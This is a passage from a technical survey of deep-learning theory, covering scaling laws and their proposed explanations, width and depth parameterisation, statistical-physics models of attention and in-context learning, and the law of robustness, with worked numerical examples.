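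Muon equalises the singular values of each update, which might make the weights harder to compress but more robust to attacks. However, the weights are the sum of many different updates, and this sum can have unequal singular values even when each update has equal ones. Compressing the weights by discarding directions also damages them differently from rounding, so a model may tolerate one and not the other.

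### Fine-tuning after long pretraining

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Jacob Springer and colleagues reported that more pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, a version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% lower on several benchmarks than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the model becoming more sensitive to any change in its weights as pretraining continues. Versions saved at different points in one run also differ in learning rate, so this comparison alone can't show that the extra data caused the lower scores. Their controlled experiments with smaller models also showed rising sensitivity.

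*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) tested how the optimisers used in pretraining and fine-tuning interact. It pretrained 1.2-billion-parameter models with AdamW or Muon, at the standard ratio of tokens to parameters and at eight times that ratio, then fine-tuned each model with each optimiser. The table gives the average score over four benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

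| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Standard data | Eight times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | AdamW | 17.3 | 25.2 |
| AdamW | Muon | 19.3 | 25.1 |
| Muon | AdamW | 18.6 | 28.5 |
| Muon | Muon | 21.2 | 31.5 |

After the shorter pretraining, fine-tuning with Muon gave better average scores whichever optimiser was used for pretraining. After the longer pretraining, it helped only the model that was also pretrained with Muon. The Muon-pretrained models may have started fine-tuning with a lower loss, so their higher scores don't prove that Muon finds solutions that are easier to fine-tune. The repeated trials varied only the fine-tuning, not the pretraining.

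Longer pretraining improved every combination. This doesn't contradict Springer and colleagues, because eight times the standard ratio is about 160 tokens per parameter, while the OLMo models were trained on roughly 2,000 or more.

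## How width, depth and data determine the loss

Larger models trained on more text usually reach a lower loss, and the trend is regular enough that developers can use small training runs to plan expensive ones. Theorists investigate this trend by studying networks of infinite width or depth, where training is simpler to analyse, and by trying to explain the formulas that describe how the loss of finite models falls as model size and training data increase.

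### Why the output scale matters in a wide network

A network with one hidden layer of n units computes

f(x) = s · (a₁φ(w₁ · x) + … + aₙφ(wₙ · x)),

where φ is a nonlinear function and s is a fixed output scale. Suppose the weights start as random numbers of ordinary size, neither growing nor shrinking with n. The n terms then have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum is about √n in size. A natural choice is s = 1/√n, which gives an initial output of about 1.

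Suppose training has to change the output by about 1. Gradient descent shifts all the units' contributions in the same direction, so the shifts don't cancel. If each term changes by δ, the output changes by s · n · δ, so δ must be about 1/(sn).

- **With s = 1/√n**, δ is about 1/√n. In a network with 10,000 units, each term changes by only 0.01.
- **With s = 1/n**, δ is about 1 at any width, so the units themselves have to change.

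In the first case, the *lazy* regime, training a very wide network leaves its internal features almost fixed, but many tiny weight changes add up to a large change in the output. Because each weight barely moves, the network behaves like its first-order approximation around the starting weights. This approximation is linear in the weights, so training it with squared error has an exact solution. The solution depends on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the outputs for two inputs respond to changes in the weights.

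The second case is the *rich* regime, in which features change during training. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 200-unit network trained to imitate a three-unit one. With a small output multiplier, the units' weights grew and clustered around the three target directions. With a multiplier 300 times larger, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly changed.

Lazy networks are a poor model of pretraining because they don't learn features and often need far more data than real networks. They may describe fine-tuning better. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to their linear approximation during fine-tuning.

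### Tuning a narrow model to train a wide one

Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, extends the rich regime to deep networks. It specifies how the initial weights, learning rates and output scale should change with width so that every layer keeps learning features at a steady rate as the network widens. For a transformer trained with Adam, making the model k times wider means dividing the hidden matrices' learning rate, their initial variance and the model's output by k, while keeping the embeddings' learning rate the same. If a learning rate of 0.008 works best at width 256, the hidden matrices of a model with width 2,048 should use 0.001.

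In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues tested this by training transformers of several widths at many learning rates on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Under the usual rules, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider. Under μP, the best base learning rate (the rate before division by k) stayed nearly constant. Developers can therefore tune a small model and reuse its settings in a large one.

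The theory behind μP concerns infinite width, so it doesn't determine how wide the small model must be. Simon and colleagues describe later evidence that a few properties of the network converge quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings.

### Two limits for depth

Depth needs its own rule, because each layer adds its output to a running total through the residual connection. With L layers, the update is

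hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + L^(−α) · Fₗ(hₗ),

where hₗ is the vector entering layer l and Fₗ is what the layer computes. If the layers' outputs point in random directions, their sum grows like √L, so α = 1/2 is enough to keep the total stable. With α = 1, each layer contributes less, and in the limit the vector changes smoothly from layer to layer. With α = 1/2, it moves more like a particle in random motion.

*Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues for α = 1 using a layer that computes F(h) = w₂w₁h. To keep the total change in h steady as depth L grows, each of the two weights must move by about L^(α−1) per step. The linear part of the layer's change to h is then about L^(−α) · L^(α−1) = 1/L. The nonlinear part comes from the product of the two weight changes and is about L^(−α) · L^(2α−2) = L^(α−2). The ratio of the nonlinear part to the linear part is therefore L^(α−1). For α = 1 this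 ratio doesn't depend on depth, but for α = 1/2 it is 1/√L, or 0.1 at 100 layers, so very deep networks with α = 1/2 become lazy within each layer.

Yang and others had argued in an earlier paper that α = 1/2 works best in practice and that settings can't transfer reliably across depths at all. Dey and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers and found that the best learning rate and initial weight scale stayed stable with α = 1, but not with α = 1/2 or with μP's width rules alone. They then compared both values of α with plain μP, which has no depth rule, in models with 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. At the best shape, with width 1,984 and 32 layers, α = 1 used 11.8% less computation than plain μP to reach the same loss. With 179 narrower layers, it used 34.4% less. α = 1/2 did worse than plain μP at both shapes.

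These results favour α = 1 for transformers of this size. The theory assumes a fixed number of training tokens, but the larger experiments used 20 tokens per parameter. The loss depended less on the learning rate in those experiments. Simon and colleagues, who cite the experiments, still consider the choice between the two limits unsettled.

### Are finite networks approximations to infinite ones?

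Many theorists assume that a real network approximates an infinite one, as a weather model on a coarse grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues call this the *Discretization Hypothesis*. It implies that finite size usually hurts performance and is worth accepting only because it saves data, time, memory and computation.

The hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide. For example, narrow networks might beat wide ones across many tasks, even after researchers had tuned the wide networks' learning rates and penalties on large weights. A single such task wouldn't be enough, since the hypothesis concerns typical behaviour. Nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely enough to prove it.

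Theorists can't explain scaling laws by taking only model size to infinity, because an infinitely large network can fit every example in a fixed dataset. They have to let model size and data grow together.

### The scaling formula and its corrections

The standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become, and α now describes model size rather than layer scaling. The other constants come from fitting the formula to many training runs.

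In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that language-model loss falls as a power of model size, data and computation. Their results favoured using most of any added computation to enlarge the model. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 44 million to 16 billion parameters and concluded that parameters and data should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed larger ones.

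Later work traced part of the disagreement to how researchers count parameters. Embeddings make up about 16 million of the roughly 42 million parameters in the smallest Chinchilla model, but only about 1% of those in the largest. Leaving them out therefore reduces the parameter count proportionally much more for small models than for large ones, which changes the slope of the fitted curve. In an analysis by Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, including the embeddings raised α from 0.135 to 0.366.

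*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. Refitting the formula with three different counts hardly changed the results, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. The exponents are less certain. Hoffmann and colleagues reported α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, while a 2024 replication found about 0.35 and 0.37.

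Many laboratories train models of several sizes at each budget, fit a parabola to the losses and take its lowest point as the best size. This method can also cause errors, because the true curve isn't a parabola and the sizes tested may not be centred on the best one. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to published data for Llama 3 and found that it overestimated the best number of training tokens by about 60%. At the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, this error would waste 6.5% of the computation, worth about $1.4 million. The paper recommends fitting all five constants directly.

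### Splitting a fixed budget

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations. This example uses the illustrative values E = 1.8172, A = 477.82, B = 2143.62, α = 0.3473 and β = 0.3672, where the exponents α and β are close to those of the 2024 replication. With a budget of 6 × 10²³ operations, ND must be about 10²³. Finding the best split between N and D takes three steps.

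1. Replace D with 10²³/N, so that the loss depends only on N.
2. Set the slope to zero. This gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, the point at which a small shift of the budget between parameters and data no longer helps.
3. Solve for N. The answer is about 75 billion parameters, which leaves 1.34 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per parameter.

The table compares this split with models four times larger and four times smaller at the same cost.

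| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from model size | Loss from data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 billion | 1.34 trillion | 0.080 | 0.076 | 1.973 |
| 299 billion | 0.33 trillion | 0.049 | 0.126 | 1.992 |
| 19 billion | 5.35 trillion | 0.129 | 0.045 | 1.992 |

Making the model four times too large or too small raises the loss by only 0.02. But because loss falls slowly with computation, the best split between model size and data could reach a loss of 1.992 with about half the budget. Developers still often choose a model smaller than the best split gives because it costs less to run after training.

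The best model size N grows with the compute budget C as C^(β/(α+β)). The exponent is 0.51 with these values of α and β and 0.45 with Hoffmann and colleagues' original ones, so small differences in the fit change the predicted N more as the budget moves further from the tested range.

### Explaining the exponents from the data

Most explanations trace the power laws to structure in the data. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan developed one based on the data's dimension d, the number of independent ways in which examples vary. A model with N parameters can divide the data into about N regions, each about N^(−1/d) across. If the model fits a smooth function with a straight piece in each region, the error is proportional to the square of the region's width, so the squared error falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.34 would then require a dimension of about 12. This predicts the exponent only if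 researchers measure d separately, and the argument is about fitting smooth functions, which is quite different from predicting words.

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, 2022) analyses the loss using the data's spectrum, which lists how much the data vary in each direction. If these amounts follow a power law, so does the loss, but the loss levels off once the spectrum's power law ends. Looking for this plateau would be a useful test of the theory, since a fit to the earlier losses alone wouldn't predict it.

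A third explanation, by Eric Michaud and colleagues, treats language as a collection of separate skills that models learn in order of frequency. If the kth most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^(−s), a model that has learned the first m skills has a remaining loss roughly proportional to m^(−(s−1)). With s = 1.34, doubling the number of learned skills reduces this loss by 21%. The theory predicts the exponent only if someone can list the skills and count how often text requires them. Word frequencies can't be used instead of skill frequencies, because their s is close to 1, which would make the exponent nearly zero.

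The loss may follow a power law even without one in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found power-law losses in models trained on random walks through graphs, although these data contain no explicit power law.

### Superposition

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes that the limit is the space available for storing features. A model of width m can represent many more than m features if their vectors overlap slightly, as in the construction for index lookup. This is called superposition. The overlap causes interference between features, measured by the squared dot product of their vectors, which averages 1/m for random unit vectors. Doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 therefore halves the average interference from 0.001 to 0.0005, and the loss from interference should halve too.

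They tested this with a small network that compresses a long list of features into m numbers and then reconstructs it. When the settings made the network store only the most common features, the loss depended on the features' frequencies, as in the skills theory. When the network stored all the features with overlaps, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for several very different frequency distributions, though it fell faster for very steep ones. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that, in the same kind of network, the 1/m law holds only above a critical width. Below that width, the network barely represents some features.

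For four families of open language models, Liu and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for width, close to the predicted 1. The squared overlaps between the output layer's vectors for different tokens also fell roughly as 1/m. The prediction has no adjustable exponent, an advantage over the skills theory. However, the wider models were usually deeper too, so the fit doesn't isolate the effect of width. Tokens are also only a stand-in for the features a model uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests testing whether interference predicts how the loss responds when width or feature statistics change.

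Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extend the argument to a full formula:

L = c₁/D^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

Here ℓ is the number of layers. They attribute the 1/ℓ term to layers that do similar work and average out one another's errors. They attribute the exponent for data to softmax, which slows learning once predictions become confident. The number of parameters N is about 12m²ℓ, so if the width m and depth ℓ grow in proportion, both are proportional to N^(1/3), and the loss from model size falls as N^(−1/3). Data and architecture should affect only the coefficients.

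The formula fits the Chinchilla data and two other model families well. For Chinchilla, it gives a best width-to-depth ratio of about 64, close to the ratio of 62 in Dey and colleagues' best large model. Earlier fits had already put both exponents near 1/3, so its agreement with those fits is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. Liu and Gore also left out runs with too little training, where the formula doesn't hold. Simon and colleagues, writing two months earlier, thought the observed exponents did not look like simple fractions.

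### Predicting the data exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate the exponent for data from two measurements. The first is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows. With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty above its final level falls as n^(−γ). The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they measure as n^(−κ). (The paper writes β for κ.)

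1. In a dataset of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√P.
2. A model can learn to use a token at distance n only if the correlation exceeds this noise, so the longest useful distance is about P^(1/(2κ)).
3. If the model quickly learns everything within that distance, the remaining loss falls as P^(−γ/(2κ)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, γ = 0.325 and κ = 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185 ± 0.013. By this estimate, a hundred times more data makes the useful context about 14 times longer. For WikiText, the predicted exponent is 0.141 ± 0.025. Small transformers trained on growing amounts of each dataset matched both predictions over most of the range tested. Rescaling the loss curves for different context lengths using γ and κ also brought them roughly onto a single line.

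This is the strongest quantitative prediction of the five explanations, because nobody adjusted the exponent to fit the curves it predicts. It still depends partly on training, since Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models at different context lengths. The test covered only models limited by data rather than size, with useful contexts of a few tens of tokens. They expect the third step to fail for shallow networks and for methods with fixed features, including lazy networks.

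The predicted exponents are about half those fitted to Chinchilla. Doubling the data would cut the remaining loss by 9% with an exponent of 0.141, but by 21% with an exponent of 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that the language statistics govern early training, when predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that softmax governs later training. Training on one large dataset well past the predicted change would test this.

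### What equal loss can hide

Loss is an average over all tokens, so a skill that matters at only a few of them barely affects it. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 at that token, and a model that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Their average losses differ by only 0.002 as a result, and the second model could make up that difference by predicting ordinary words slightly better.

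Models with similar loss can also score differently on individual benchmarks. Two of Dey and colleagues' models had losses of 2.302 and 2.326 but the same average score, 54.3%. The model with the lower loss was better at predicting the last word of a passage (54.3% against 51.7%) and worse at yes-or-no questions (58.4% against 61.3%). Liu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that models with equal loss but different amounts of superposition might also differ in reasoning or in how well they respond to reinforcement learning.

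Models with equal loss can also differ in robustness, as the earlier two-weight examples showed for attacks and for noise in the weights. A scaling law fitted to loss on ordinary text doesn't capture these differences, so researchers have to measure separately how robustness changes with size.

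## Exact models from statistical physics

Statistical physicists can explain a magnet's behaviour without tracking each atom. To study learning in the same way, they choose a simple source of random data and a simple model, then let the amount of data and the model size grow to infinity in a fixed ratio. In this limit, a few averages, called order parameters, can describe a model with billions of weights. The equations for these averages often show a phase transition, an abrupt change in behaviour at a particular ratio of data to model size.

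### A magnet with one order parameter

The mean-field magnet has N spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Its order parameter is the average spin, m. The energy is −½JNm², where J is the coupling strength, so it is lowest when all spins are aligned. Only two arrangements meet this condition, but far more have about half the spins up and half down. The entropy, Ns(m), is the logarithm of the number of arrangements with average m.

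At temperature T, the probability of finding the average m is proportional to e^(−βNf(m)), where β = 1/T and

f(m) = −½Jm² − T s(m).

This is the free energy per spin, the energy minus the temperature times the entropy. The most likely m minimises it, and setting the slope to zero gives

m = tanh(βJm).

Zero is always a solution. For small m, the right side is about βJm. If βJ is at most 1, the right side stays below m for every positive m, so zero is the only solution. If βJ is above 1, the right side starts out above m, but tanh never exceeds 1, so the two sides must meet again at some positive m. By symmetry, −m is a solution too.

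| βJ | Positive solution |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | None |
| 1.0 | None |
| 1.1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 2.0 | 0.96 |

At βJ = 1.5, βf is −0.808 at the positive solution and −0.693 at zero. This difference of 0.115 per spin makes the magnetised state about three times as likely as the unmagnetised one with 10 spins and about e¹¹⁵ times as likely with 1,000, which is why transitions are sharp only in large systems.

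### From spins to weights

In a learning problem, the weights replace the spins and the training loss replaces the energy, as in singular learning theory. Theorists usually study a student model that estimates a teacher model's unknown weights from random inputs and the teacher's outputs. The order parameter is the overlap between the student's weights and the teacher's. The ratio of examples to unknown weights plays a similar role to βJ.

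The energy now depends on a random dataset. Let Z be the sum of e^(−βE) over all settings of the weights. The free energy is −T log Z, and theorists need its average over datasets. They can't average Z before taking the logarithm, because rare datasets with a very large Z would dominate. If Z is 1 for 99 datasets in 100 and a million for the other one, the average of log Z is 0.14, but the logarithm of the average is 9.2.

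The replica method avoids the logarithm with the identity

log Z = limit of (Zˢ − 1)/s as s approaches 0.

For a whole number s, Zˢ describes s copies of the student, called replicas, that all learn from the same data. The average of Zˢ is often easy to calculate. Theorists then extend the formula from whole numbers to values of s near zero. This step isn't rigorous, because different formulas can agree at every whole number. For example, adding sin(πs) to a formula doesn't change its values at whole numbers.

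Mathematicians have nevertheless confirmed some replica predictions by other means. In 2006, Michel Talagrand proved Giorgio Parisi's formula for the free energy of a spin glass, a magnet with random couplings. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, note that phase transitions in networks without attention have also been proved rigorously. The original papers on the models of attention and token sequences below don't give complete proofs, so simulations are an important check.

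### Softmax attention as a memory

A Hopfield network, introduced in 1982, is a memory that recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) describes the classic version, in which a state q of +1s and −1s has energy −½qᵀWq and the matrix W is built from the stored patterns. Each update replaces q with the signs of Wq. The network can store about 0.138d random patterns of d entries each if small errors are acceptable.

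Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, changed the energy and allowed continuous values. For stored patterns x₁, …, x_N and a state ξ, their energy is

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ · ξ) + ½|ξ|² + constant.

Its slope is zero when ξ equals the average of the patterns weighted by softmax(β xᵢ · ξ). The update therefore replaces ξ with this average. If ξ is a query, the patterns are keys and β = 1/√d, the softmax weights are the attention weights. Another matrix then turns the average of the keys into a combination of values.

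With two perpendicular patterns of length 1, this memory follows the magnet's equation. Let m be the difference between their softmax weights. Each update after the first changes m to tanh(βm/2), so the threshold is β = 2. Starting from the state (0.8, 0.3), with patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1):

- **At β = 4**, the next states are (0.88, 0.12) and (0.95, 0.05), and the memory settles at (0.98, 0.02), close to the first pattern.
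- **At β = 1**, it settles at (0.5, 0.5), the average of both patterns.

Ramsauer and colleagues prove that when patterns are well separated, a single update is typically enough to retrieve a pattern. This matters because an attention layer makes only one update. They also prove that the number of random patterns the memory can store grows exponentially with d. In one of their settings, the guarantee is about 11 patterns for d = 75, and the same formula gives more than 100 million for d = 300.

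In a transformer's self-attention, the stored patterns come from the tokens in the prompt, so this result describes retrieval within a forward pass. It doesn't predict which queries and keys training will produce. Attention is also a special case of a larger family of memory models. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) derives attention from a modern Hopfield network in the adiabatic limit, where some of the network's variables adjust instantly to the others, and uses the more general dynamics to design a new attention layer.

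### Attention by position or by meaning

Cui and colleagues ask when attention learns to use the content of tokens instead of their positions. Their student model has one layer and one head, uses the same weight vector q for queries and keys, and has no value matrix. Each input consists of two tokens with independent Gaussian entries. The student marks their positions by adding 1 to every entry of the first token and subtracting 1 from every entry of the second.

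The teacher mixes the two tokens with attention weights that are partly fixed by position, with share ω, and partly based on content. Two order parameters describe the student: the overlaps of q with the teacher's weights and with the position vectors. The equations have two main solutions.

- **Positional:** q overlaps with the position vectors but not with the teacher's weights.
- **Semantic:** q overlaps with the teacher's weights but not with the position vectors.

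The control parameter is n/d, the number of examples divided by the length of a token vector. As n/d rises past a threshold α_c(ω), the solution with the lower training loss switches from the positional one to the semantic one. This switch is abrupt, whereas the magnet's m grows continuously from zero. The threshold has no simple formula, but it generally rises with ω because a more positional task gives weaker evidence about content.

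Attention may still do worse than a linear layer that mixes tokens by position alone, even after it learns the semantic solution. Cui and colleagues compared the two. In the example they plot, with ω = 0.3, attention did worse while it used the positional solution and did better only above a second threshold. This threshold was at or above α_c in every setting they tested.

Simulations with d = 1,000 agreed well with the predicted losses and overlaps, but the researchers started gradient descent near the position vectors or at the teacher's own weights, which are unknown in real training. From random starting weights, training could reach either solution or get stuck at a different one, so the theory predicts which solution is best but not which one training finds.

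### Why a sequence is easier than one long list

A text of L tokens with d numbers each could also be given to a network as a single list of Ld numbers. Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear Sequence Regression*, calculate how much data a model can save by keeping the two dimensions separate. In their model, each input X is an L × d table of independent Gaussian numbers, and the label is

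y = (sum over positions a and entries i of X_ai S_ia)/√(Ld), with S = UV/√r.

U is a d × r matrix that acts on the entries of each token, and V is an r × L matrix that acts on positions. The model has no attention. It corresponds to a simple transformer reduced to its residual connections, with an embedding at the start and a linear output at the end.

The control parameter is n/(dL). With exact labels, the best possible learner recovers S perfectly once

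n = r(d + L − r)

if r is smaller than both d and L. Otherwise it needs dL examples, as linear regression on the flattened list always does. With d = L = 1,000 and r = 200, the threshold is 360,000 examples instead of a million. At 360,000 examples, linear regression would still have 64% of its initial error. Counting the free parameters in S gives the same threshold, though the replica calculation also predicts the error before it.

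The sharp thresholds described in EPFL's *How AIs understand words*, at which learning jumps from useless to effective, occur only in very narrow models. With r = 1 and d = L = 1,000, even the best learner gains almost nothing from fewer than about 1,000 examples. When r grows in proportion to d, the error starts falling with the first examples and reaches zero without a jump. If the labels are noisy, the error stays above zero at every finite n/(dL).

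A message-passing algorithm, which repeatedly updates its estimate of S, matched the predicted error in simulations with dimensions around 100. Gradient descent with a carefully tuned learning rate had about twice the lowest possible error, but averaging the solutions from 32 starting points reduced it to that minimum. With noisy labels, the error stayed above the minimum even after averaging.

### Recovering a full attention matrix

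Cui and colleagues give queries and keys a single direction, while real attention heads use many. *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* (Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) lets the number of directions, r, grow in proportion to d. The tokens are again independent Gaussian vectors, and queries and keys share one d × r matrix. For each input of T tokens, the learner receives the teacher's full T × T table of attention weights.

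The control parameter is n/d². If r is less than d, the best learner recovers the product of the query and key matrices perfectly at

n = (rd − r²/2) · 2/(T² + T − 2).

The first factor counts the unknowns, and the second reflects the (T² + T − 2)/2 independent numbers that each example provides. With two tokens, each example provides two, because each of the table's two rows sums to one and so contains one free number. For d = 1,000, r = 500 and T = 2, there are 375,000 unknowns, and the threshold is 187,500 examples. The sharpness of the softmax doesn't change this threshold, because the learner can take logarithms to recover the scores up to a constant in each row.

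Perfect recovery requires this precision. If the table records only which token received the highest score, no finite n/d² is enough, and the error falls roughly as 1/n. Real text provides even less direct information, since it contains the next token but no attention weights.

Simulations with d = 100 matched the theory for both kinds of table. For softmax, averaged gradient descent again came close to the best possible error, and even single runs seemed to reach zero error at the predicted threshold. Boncoraglio and colleagues say this is still unexplained. Their framework also covers several layers, but the exact calculation for that case requires solving an open problem about separating several matrices from correlated noise.

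### Learning a task from the prompt

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without changing the weights. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) studies it with prompts that contain ℓ pairs of a vector x and a number y = w · x + noise, followed by a new x. Each prompt uses one hidden task vector w, and the model must predict y for the new x.

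Their model is a simplified form of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. It computes the average of yᵢxᵢ over the examples, which is a rough estimate of w up to scale, and multiplies it by a learned matrix. The inputs, tasks and noise are Gaussian. Three ratios control learning:

- ℓ/d, because each prompt must reveal the d entries of w
- k/d, where k is the number of different tasks in training
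- n/d², because the model learns about d² weights from n prompts

Lu and colleagues distinguish memorising tasks from real in-context learning by comparing the error on new tasks with the error on training tasks. When prompts are long and training prompts plentiful, the gap for k training tasks in d dimensions is about 1 − k/d for k below d if there is little noise, and zero for k above d. With d = 100, training on 50 tasks leaves a gap of about 0.5, while the typical squared answer is about 1. The gap arises because 50 task vectors span at most 50 directions, so training gives the model no information about the rest. A method that only chooses among memorised tasks would need exponentially many of them to do well on new ones.

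The number of prompts has its own critical value, n = d², where the model can only just fit its training data. The error peaks near this value. For long prompts, many tasks and a noise variance of 0.01, the formula for d = 100 gives an error of 0.52 with 5,000 prompts, 1.01 with 9,900 and 0.02 with 20,000. Linear regression shows the same double descent, and a penalty on large weights reduces the peak.

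Simulations of the simplified model with d = 100 matched the curves. Lu and colleagues also trained softmax transformers with up to three layers on vectors of 20 to 80 entries. The critical number of prompts grew as d to a power between 1.66 and 2.13, close to the predicted 2. The gap between new and old tasks also shrank as k/d approached 1, and was near zero at a slightly smaller k/d than in the linear theory. These transformers went through their data thousands of times, but language models mostly see new text at each step, so Lu and colleagues don't expect the double-descent peak there.

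### How far the thresholds transfer

The transformer experiments suggest that some predictions still hold when the architecture changes. They used the same Gaussian data as the theory, so they don't test whether the predictions hold for real text. For certain regression problems, only the mean and covariance of the data affect the error in the limit, so Gaussian data can replace real data. But tokens in a sentence depend on one another in more complicated ways than mean and covariance capture, and none of these models includes grammar or facts.

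The thresholds also can't be converted directly into token counts. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model has width d = 4,096, so d² is about 17 million, while its training data contained 2 trillion tokens. If a threshold near n = d² applied to text as a whole, the model would have passed it almost at once. A transition later in training would have to depend on the count of something rarer than tokens, such as examples relevant to a particular skill.

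In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many sudden gains in language models come from the choice of metric, so an abrupt improvement need not be a phase transition. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the tokens are independent, a gradual rise in accuracy per token from 80% to 90% to 95% raises the score from 11% to 35% to 60%. A better test for a phase transition is to train models of several sizes and check whether the change gets sharper as size grows and occurs at the same ratio of data to size, as it should at a true transition.

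### Derived results and analogies

Physics can also supply terms for systems whose equations nobody has solved. *A Theory of LLM Information Susceptibility* (Song and Zhu, 2026) borrows the term susceptibility, which means a system's response to a small push. For the magnet, susceptibility can be calculated from the model. A weak external field h changes the equation to m = tanh(β(Jm + h)), so below the threshold m is about βh/(1 − βJ). At βJ = 0.9, coupling between spins makes the response ten times as large.

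Song and Zhu define susceptibility as the gain in a system's performance from a little more computation. They hypothesise that adding a fixed language model to process the results of a search can't increase this gain when the budget is large. They support this with an argument from information theory, which they say is not a formal proof, and with experiments on five Qwen models.

In Tetris, a search algorithm proposed moves and a language model chose among them. A straight-line fit to the number of cleared lines had a slope of 1.4 for the search alone and 0.5 with the language models. On 60 AIME mathematics problems, a model that selected among sampled answers could beat a majority vote with five or fewer samples. Song and Zhu also varied the model generating the answers and measured how much the selector's accuracy rose for each unit of improvement in the majority vote. This ratio fell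 below 1 at about 12 samples. Using larger models for both generating and selecting could do better than keeping the selector fixed.

The experiments give useful evidence about when a selector helps, but the hypothesis can't be a general law in its ratio form. Suppose a search with budget B has an error rate of 1/B, and a poor selector doubles it to 2/B. Performance is then worse at every budget but improves twice as fast with B, so the ratio is 2. If the hypothesis instead compares only the limiting gains, both are normally zero, because performance can't exceed its maximum. Unlike the solved attention models, this theory has no equations for the language model from which to derive a bound.

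Proposals to use renormalisation for AI safety are at an earlier stage. Renormalisation removes small-scale details from a model and calculates how the remaining parts interact. In a chain of spins where each interacts only with its neighbours, with coupling K, summing over every second spin leaves a chain of the same kind with coupling K′, where tanh K′ = tanh² K. Starting from K = 1, four rounds reduce tanh K from 0.76 to 0.58, 0.34, 0.11 and then 0.01, so distant spins are almost independent.

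In 2025, Lauren Greenspan and Dmitry Vaintrob proposed using renormalisation to interpret neural networks, in the hope of finding a simpler description that keeps the features that matter for a model's behaviour. Simon and colleagues mention renormalisation only as a physical parallel to the way different networks behave similarly. In the spin chain, distance determines which details to remove, and the calculation gives their exact effect on the rest. A language model has no single equivalent of distance, and a detail that barely affects average behaviour could still cause a rare and dangerous failure. To support a safety claim, a renormalisation method would need a bound on how much the discarded details can change the behaviour in question.

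## Model size and robustness to changed inputs and corrupted data

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved the most widely known worst-case bound linking robustness to model size. Their law of robustness implies that a model needs far more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit the data at all.

### The law of robustness

Suppose a model with p parameters learns from n examples. Each example has an input of d numbers, scaled to a length of about 1, and a label between −1 and 1. The labels contain random noise with variance σ². If the model's average squared error on the training data is below σ² by a margin ε, it must have fitted some of the noise. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of the order

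(ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. With a million examples and d = 1,000, nd is a billion. Leaving out ε/σ, the bound changes with model size as follows.

| Parameters | Lipschitz constant at least about |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 32 |
| 100 million | 3.2 |
| 1 billion | 1 |

A million parameters are roughly enough to fit a million labels, but the output must then change about 32 times as fast as the input in some places. Reducing this ratio to order one takes about a thousand times as many parameters.

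These values ignore constant factors, so they show how the bound scales but aren't guarantees. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants. For Gaussian inputs and a million parameters, its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most about 0.03 in this example.

### Why a smooth fit needs more parameters

The proof starts with the probability that a single fixed function f with Lipschitz constant L fits random labels of +1 and −1.

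1. In high dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value at most inputs. The proof assumes a precise form of this property, called isoperimetry: the probability that f differs from its average by t or more is at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant.
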